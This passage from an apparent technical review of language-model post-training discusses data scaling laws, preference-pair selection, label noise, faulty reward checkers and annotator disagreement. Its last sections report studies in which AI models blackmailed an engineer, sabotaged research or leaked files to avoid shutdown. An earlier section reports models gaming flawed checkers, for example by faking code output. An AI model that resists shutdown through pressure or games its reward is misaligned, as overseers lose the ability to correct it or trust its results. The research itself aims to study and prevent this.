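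These results are strong evidence that the gain grows far more slowly than the dataset. They are weaker evidence that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ rather than $\log M$, because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each fit also had a free starting level and slope, so it tested only the shape of the curve. The 12% in the example above comes from the theory and isn't a measurement.

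The theory also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so learning that one polite refusal is good doesn't help predict the reward of a similar one. Real reward models generalise from such similarities, and in this experiment they had to, because every test answer was new to them. The theory accounts for this only through the overlap parameter. The curve fits anyway, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain why it should.

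The experiment also increased $M$ in an unusual way, by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. If new prompts help more than new answers, as Hou and colleagues found for maths, then 10,000 comparisons spread over 10,000 prompts could be more useful than the 10,000 tested here, which covered about 33 prompts. Aouad and colleagues left testing with human labels and training a model on the rewards for future work.

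Their law suggests an explanation for the plateau that Hou and colleagues saw. During that training, the assistant moved further from its starting point, which increased $K$, while the amount of data behind the reward model, $M$, stayed the same. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, more optimisation can't improve the answers and may make them worse.

### Choosing pairs

If ten times the data adds so little, discarding some of it should lose even less. By the simple form of the bound, a developer with 271,000 pairs who discards 30% of them at random lowers the limit by only 1.4%. A filter that removes bad pairs could easily make up for that.

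Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, select pairs by their margin, the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller mislabels a pair 45% of the time when the margin is 0.2 but only 5% of the time when it is 3, so pairs with large margins should have fewer wrong labels.

They estimate each margin twice. One estimate comes from an existing reward model. The other comes from a small language model that they first train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and it measures how much more the training favoured the preferred response than the rejected one. They convert both margins to probabilities that the label is right, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and combine them:

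$$P = \frac{P_1 P_2}{P_1 P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

Two estimates of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top.

Deng and colleagues used this method to choose 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them with DPO. The table shows each model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

| Dataset | 2,000 random pairs | 2,000 chosen pairs | Full dataset |
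|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 46.5% | 83.3% | 36.8% |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | 84.3% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 82.9% | 91.7% | 81.0% |

Models trained on the chosen pairs outperformed those trained on the full dataset in two of three comparisons and came close in the third. Models trained on random pairs also outperformed the full-data models twice, so the selection method explains only part of the gain. The full-data models also got more training, which may partly explain their worse performance, rather than bad pairs alone.

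Selecting on only one of the two margins could do worse than random selection. This happened on HH-RLHF with the existing reward model's margin, and the small DPO model's margin did much worse than random on TL;DR.

A second test gives clearer evidence that the choice of pairs matters. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on 6,000 selected pairs, a tenth of the data, from either UltraFeedback or a variant with new responses. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the selected tenth beat the full dataset on AlpacaEval 2 by about 1.4 to 4 points after correction for length, while a random tenth did worse than the full dataset. But an LLM judge produced all these scores too, and it may share the reward model's biases.

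Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used tests with right answers. They pooled five public datasets, had a language model rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and scored both responses in each pair with a reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 20 to 30% of pairs. They discarded those pairs, along with poor prompts, duplicates and pairs whose preferred response scored low. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than the Tülu 3 preference data, the best of the five datasets.

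With this smaller set, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher average over 14 benchmarks than with the Tülu 3 pairs (54.2 against 54.0), but it did worse on coding, competition maths and following precise instructions. The filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information, which fell from 49% of the pairs to 29%. Djuhera and colleagues added back 17,000 maths and coding pairs and 3,000 requests for information or reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data. It raised the Llama average to 56.0, and all eight models they tried had a higher average with UltraMix than with the Tülu 3 data.

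Two features of the study make the gain look somewhat larger than filtering alone would produce. UltraMix draws on five datasets, so it may benefit from their variety, and the main comparison doesn't include a random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same pool. The team also chose which data to add back after seeing where the first version had lost points, then tested the revised version on the same benchmarks.

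The kind of contrast within a pair also seems to matter. DPO on the Olmo 3 data relied on one response being much better than the other, and Ettinger and colleagues found that the best number of pairs differed from task to task. Shen and colleagues instead looked for pairs whose responses differed in content, as measured by text embeddings. For reward models of a billion parameters or more, these were hardly better than random pairs. A difference in quality may be the more useful signal because two answers can use very different words and be equally good. Developers can also choose pairs before anyone labels them, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes, since human labels cost more than generated answers.

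### Tens of millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that much larger preference datasets can still help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after curation and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on them. The best of these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

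Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set did not improve the reward model. A model trained on the popular public datasets, pooled without curation, scored 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

The curation began with human annotators, who checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models but made the final decisions themselves. The team then trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Language models labelled those, with related human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the team filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically. They kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and with at least one other automatic judge. When people later inspected a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels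 the filter had kept.

The table shows average reward-model scores during the eight rounds, before the automatic stage.

| Treatment of the data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance made the largest difference, although people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The checking method also mattered. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included outside tools. Liu and colleagues didn't have the time or money to run the automatic stage without human guidance, so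 the advantage of guidance might have shrunk with millions more pairs.

These results conflict less with the square-root-log law than they first seem to. In an earlier version of the project, about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the data, were already enough for an 8B model to beat the previous best. Going from 290,000 to 26 million pairs is a ninetyfold increase, which raises the limit by 17% under the simple form of the law. Such slow growth can still be worthwhile if the extra pairs cost little and their labels are good. The comparison is only rough, because the benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks responses correctly, while the law concerns how good the chosen responses are. But the better ranking did carry over to an assistant. Training Llama 3.1 8B against the new reward model raised its average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 when it was trained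 against the team's earlier 27B reward model.

Millions of preference pairs may help even without human curation. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using users' votes as labels. As the data grew, models of every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters got better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off topic. On questions with right answers, only the 72B model improved consistently. On tests of which answers people or GPT-4 preferred, more data did not help at any size.

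Length seems to be part of the explanation. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which users preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Most of the later progress was on pairs where users preferred the shorter answer. A model that has learned not to favour long answers will lose points on a test whose judges do favour them, so the model may have learned from the extra data even if its curve on such a test is flat.

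The source of the data mattered here as well. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7B model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0 on Reddit and 69.0 on Quora. Wang and colleagues then trained the Stack Exchange models further on ordinary preference data. Starting from models trained on users' existing votes helped most where careful labels were scarce. It raised the 72B model's accuracy at judging code from 60.8% to 69.3% when the further training used 7,000 carefully labelled pairs, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% when it used a different set of 800,000 pairs.

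## How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Large preference datasets contain many wrong labels. Annotators get tired and pick the worse response, and the language models that replace them have their own biases. Automatic checks also make mistakes, such as when the reference answer is wrong or the checker rejects a correct answer in an unusual format. Training can tolerate a surprisingly large share of these errors if they are random, but errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm.

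### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and each label then has a chance $e$, the noise rate, of flipping. A ends up as the recorded winner if a labeller chose A and the label stayed, or if a labeller chose B and the label flipped:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

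Random flips therefore multiply every preference's distance from one half by the same factor, $1-2e$. With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.3$, the recorded preference is $0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.62$, so the distance shrinks from 0.3 to 0.12, but A still wins most of the comparisons. The preferred response still wins most comparisons at any noise rate below one half. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the less preferred response.

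Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a model minimising the DPO loss on flipped labels learns exactly this weakened preference. It ranks the two responses correctly but with less confidence than it should.

The loss of confidence is greater for stronger preferences. In the example, the difference in reward between A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.49. For a nearly unanimous preference, with $p = 0.99$, it falls from 4.6 to 0.83. The second preference was more than three times as strong as the first, but after the flips it is less than twice as strong, so a developer can't fully undo the loss by scaling up all the rewards.

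### The price in data

More labels can make up for random flips. The random error in an estimate from $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if the signal is $1-2e$ times as strong, the developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect it as reliably.

| Noise rate | Signal left | Labels needed, as a multiple | What 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
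| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

The rule is most accurate when the two responses are preferred almost equally often. When one response is preferred 80% of the time, the multiple at 30% noise is about 9, because flipping labels also makes them more variable.

Losing five-sixths of a dataset's value need not be disastrous, because additional preference pairs add little. Under the square-root-log law that Aouad and colleagues propose, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,600 lowers the limit on the gain by only about 10%. However, their theorem requires more comparisons for the law to apply when labels are noisy.

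### Correcting for a known noise rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Write $L(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w, y_l) - e\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose a pair has a loss of 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the wrong one, and the noise rate is 30%. If the recorded label is correct, the corrected loss is $(0.7 \times 0.31 - 0.3 \times 1.31)/0.4$, or −0.44. If it is wrong, the corrected loss is 2.06. The recorded label is correct 70% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the loss with the correct label.

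The correction doesn't recover the lost information. Losses on single pairs now range from −0.44 to 2.06 instead of from 0.31 to 1.31, so the model needs more pairs to average out the extra variation. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained model is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this limit constant as the noise rises again takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

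The proof assumes that the developer knows the noise rate $e$ and that a linear function of fixed features determines the model's preferences. In practice, the developer has to tune $e$ on held-out data. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, robust DPO withstood high noise better than ordinary DPO.

Liang and colleagues show that with DPO, it is difficult to filter out wrong labels by discarding the examples with the highest losses. When the noise rate is 30% and people prefer the better response 60% of the time, a wrong label is guaranteed a higher loss than a correct one only once the model is within 4 percentage points of its final probabilities. A model halfway through training is unlikely to be that close.

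### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in each of four preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. As the derivation predicts, their probabilities moved towards one half, but their rankings mostly stayed the same.

The lower figure, 78.9% of peak accuracy, comes from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. The same model kept 93.3% on UltraFeedback. The 78.9% is worse than it looks, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, it would keep 71% of that even if it learned nothing. Keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, which is 5 points better than guessing instead of 20.

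A reward model's accuracy also doesn't show how much confidence it loses when labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that, for one small model, the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong. For a larger model, this took about 33%. In RLHF, halving every reward difference has the same effect on the optimal model as doubling the penalty $\beta$ on moving away from the reference model.

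A reward model is still biased when its training labels carry no information. With half the labels flipped, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Training an assistant against this reward model would mostly teach it to write longer responses.

Published noise rates aren't always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with random ones instead of flipping them, so roughly half of the replaced labels should still identify the better response. Randomising half the labels is therefore closer to a noise rate of 25% than of 50%. The average RewardBench score fell from 84.3 to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels randomised and to 75.7 with half.

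*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how wrong labels affect the assistant itself. The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarise posts and hold conversations. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they knew the correct label for every pair and could corrupt as many as they wanted.

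Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This pattern is expected from the number of labels needed to offset the noise, which less than doubles between 10% and 20% noise but quadruples between 30% and 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and became harmful at 50%.

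Gao and colleagues also tried noise that mostly affects close comparisons, and noise from errors in the judge's scores. At the same noise rate, all three kinds did similar harm. But none of them favoured a particular feature of a response, such as its length, so we can't infer much from this result about biased labellers. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, generally didn't help.

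### Rewards for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seemed for a while to tolerate errors even better. In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. *Spurious Rewards* gives the resulting gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
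| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues concluded that wrong answers worked almost as well as right ones because the training amplified habits the model already had from pretraining. They did not conclude that checking answers is unnecessary. They traced the amplification to clipping, a limit on how much one training step can change a token's probability, which can favour likely behaviour even when the reward carries no information.

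The result doesn't hold for models in general. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that with random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (March 2026) questioned whether the "wrong" answers in the data were actually wrong. These were responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the reference answer. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference gave only one, and in other cases the checker did not recognise the same answer in a different form.

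They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and compared these with the supposedly wrong answers, using a symbolic checker and an LLM judge. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. On MATH-500 the gap was 9 points, compared with 5 in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The model still scored higher than before training, but no higher than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The earlier gain was real, but little of it seems to have come from the wrong answers themselves.

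Performance fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a drop of 1.5 points at 10% wrong and 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no safe threshold. They also tested five improved algorithms with half the answers wrong. All five scored 3 to 7 points below ordinary training on clean data, including one that corrects for noise and had been given the true noise rate.

Such a correction assumes that errors are random, but these weren't. The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained, so the model was already inclined to give them. It earned rewards two and a half times as high on the wrong answers as on the correct ones, and training strengthened its existing mistakes.

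BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries meant to answer them, contains natural errors. When 600 of its examples were corrected by hand, with a second person verifying each correction, 372 of the queries (62%) were found to be wrong. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. The test questions were also corrected, because nearly a third of them had contained errors.

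Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the evidence, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on fresh problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both this explanation and the one based on clipping. It finds the clipping effect too weak to act as a training signal, and proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

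### A threshold for faulty checkers

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked in January 2026 how many of each reinforcement learning can tolerate. Their answer depends on a single number:

$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$ and a coin flip has $J = 0$. If both kinds of mistake have the same rate $e$, then $J = 1-2e$, which is also the factor by which random label flips shrink a preference.

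Let $w$ be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are wrong. In a simplified model of training that compares each answer with others to the same problem, Rad and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. A checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.3$, and wrong answers become rarer. One that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has $J = -0.1$, and wrong answers take over.

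In this theory, noise only slows learning as long as $J$ stays above zero, and the model eventually becomes just as accurate. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems confirmed that learning collapsed when $J$ fell below zero. But according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, noise also lowered final accuracy when $J$ was above zero. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, but at $J = 0.3$ it scored only 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Real training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can leave the model less accurate when training ends. A KL penalty can also keep the model from reaching full accuracy, however long it trains.

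In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerated more wrong labels. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for all the answers to a problem. The average score stayed within about 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Because they used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly 3 points.

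Their title seems to contradict Zhu and Kang, but the two papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem whose results were inverted in one pass would probably have correct results in the next, and the errors averaged out, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong in every pass. Even in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, inverting the results of individual answers at a rate of 10% lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for inverting whole groups. Replacing the test program with a 4-billion-parameter language model lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.704.

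### When errors follow a pattern

The derivation for random flips also shows how an average noise rate can mislead. Suppose labellers choose wrongly 90% of the time on one kind of pair, such as a concise, correct answer against a long, confident, wrong one. If these pairs make up 5% of the data and the noise rate on the rest is 5%, the overall rate is only 9%. Yet on the affected pairs, a true preference of 0.8 for the correct answer becomes 0.26 in the labels, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer, and more labels of the same kind would make it more certain.

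In reinforcement learning, the problem can grow during training because the model generates the answers and can learn to produce more of those that are wrongly rewarded. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could compute, and added specific faults to the checker that graded the models' answers.

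Random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a common mathematical format also only delayed it, because the model soon stopped using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right number, nearly every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps. Learning then stalled because the rewards no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

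Gupta and Joshi report two runs in which the checker accepted any response containing a particular word, "Certainly" in one and "python" in the other. Clean training reached 85.6% accuracy. With "Certainly", the model added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", the model began to write code that it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%.

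The initial error rate did not predict the damage, because the checker rarely makes the mistake when the model rarely writes "python". The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much using it raised its reward. A word that triggered the fault only half the time did not cause this damage.

These faults are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe natural ones that work the same way. One LLM judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it consisted of "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete tests for Python programs raised training rewards by 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps.

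The structure of errors reportedly matters more than their rate. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. LLM judges more often accept wrong answers, which is riskier if the model being trained can learn to cause this error. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

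### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise rates for five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
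| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | People | 47.8% |

These figures are rough. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of UltraFeedback labels, nearly four times Pan and colleagues' estimate. Neither number is a direct count of errors, because the reward model makes mistakes too.

The figure for SHP is hard to believe. If 47.8% of its labels were random errors, even a perfect judge would disagree with at least that share of them, yet Gao and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of only 26.3% for a reward model on this dataset. One likely reason for the high estimate is that Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example, so a good answer that lost to a better one looks mislabelled. Still, HH-RLHF does seem noisier than most datasets. Shen and colleagues suspected this because, as they flipped more labels, reward models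 trained on it lost confidence faster.

### When disagreement isn't error

If people prefer A to B with probability 0.8, a fifth of honest labels will favour B. Two annotators will agree on this pair only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. The agreement rates of 73% and 76% that Shen and colleagues cite for two well-known projects could therefore occur without any labelling errors.

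*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined real disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. It left out cases where the preferences were all slight. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for disagreement, often more than one per pair.

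| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators could reasonably prefer either.

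In the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) conclude from these results that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. Even that share may be too high, because the last row of the table counts mistakes in the responses that some annotators may have noticed but thought unimportant. The percentages also come from a small sample and depend on the researchers' interpretation of other people's motives.

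Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise and keep only the majority's choice, so a pair that split three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each response distinguished the two kinds of pair better.

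A filter that removes labels a reward model disagrees with could also remove the preferences of a minority. If 40% of users want short answers, deleting their labels makes the dataset more consistent but less representative of what users want.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which is that some annotators answer a question without having an opinion on it, and others form one on the spot, influenced by its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two datasets for annotators who were inconsistent on items that should have received similar ratings. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

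Removing any group of annotators would reverse some close votes, so the first figure partly reflects how close the votes were. The shift in the average is stronger evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more such answers would not cancel out the bias.

Repeating a question can reveal an annotator who answers at random, but not one who consistently understands it differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently, but their labels will still conflict. Neither has made a mistake, so the remedy is a clearer question.

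## Whether a small dataset changes behaviour in situations it does not cover

Even perfectly labelled examples cover only some of the situations an assistant will face. A gap in maths training data usually reduces accuracy only a little, but a single gap in safety data can matter more than everything the training got right. Suppose a model behaves well in 999 of 1,000 kinds of situation, but in the other one it leaks a company's files to avoid being replaced. Few companies would want to use it, even though its average score would be 99.9%.

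LIMA's 13 safety examples left a gap of this kind, as the model handled blatant harmful requests more safely than disguised ones. A developer who discovers such a gap can write examples of the right behaviour in that situation and train on them. The test score will improve whether the model has learned a general principle or only how to act in that situation, so a good score is then weak evidence about situations the developer hasn't thought of.

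### Refusing, explaining and advising

Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, they and other companies' models sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for training data that would stop this. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of "honeypot", scenarios that tempt the model to reach its goal unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

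The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts helped surprisingly little. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about ethical uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it now spent more of its response explaining why.

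| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most efficient dataset contained no honeypots. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with the assistant's own survival never at stake. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without a person's approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge.

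A model trained on three million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of honeypot data. The advice also seemed to generalise better, since the model trained on it scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on either the small or the large honeypot set. Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways.

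The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude reread each response beside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

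Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data itself. It could evidently give good advice when given the constitution and a chance to revise, so the training seems to have taught it to use an existing ability by default more than it taught ethics from nothing. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but they haven't isolated that cause, since the advice and honeypot datasets also differ in topic and in how the team produced them.

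Training in more varied settings also helped. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning prompts for harmlessness were plain chats. When the team added tool descriptions to some of them and used more varied system prompts, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

### What a model does when fine-tuning is silent

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model acted as an agent with access to email. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations so unlike its safety training, a model reverts to the behaviour that its pretraining text makes likely. A prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the start of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI fights back.

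They tested this explanation by changing the AI's name in one of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly specific to the character of Claude.

If pretraining expectations are the problem, changing them should help even when the fine-tuning data stays the same. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. The stories weren't written to address blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. A much larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed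 at harmlessness.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied these expectations from the start of training. They define a base model's **alignment prior** as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when prompted to act as a particular character. To see what shapes this prior, they pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

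The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
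| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test of generalisation, because the documents included about 2,800 stories and articles, on average, for each scenario in the first. The result in the second column is striking, but a language model generated both sets of scenarios from writing about AI safety, so the "other" scenarios weren't very different from those in the first column.

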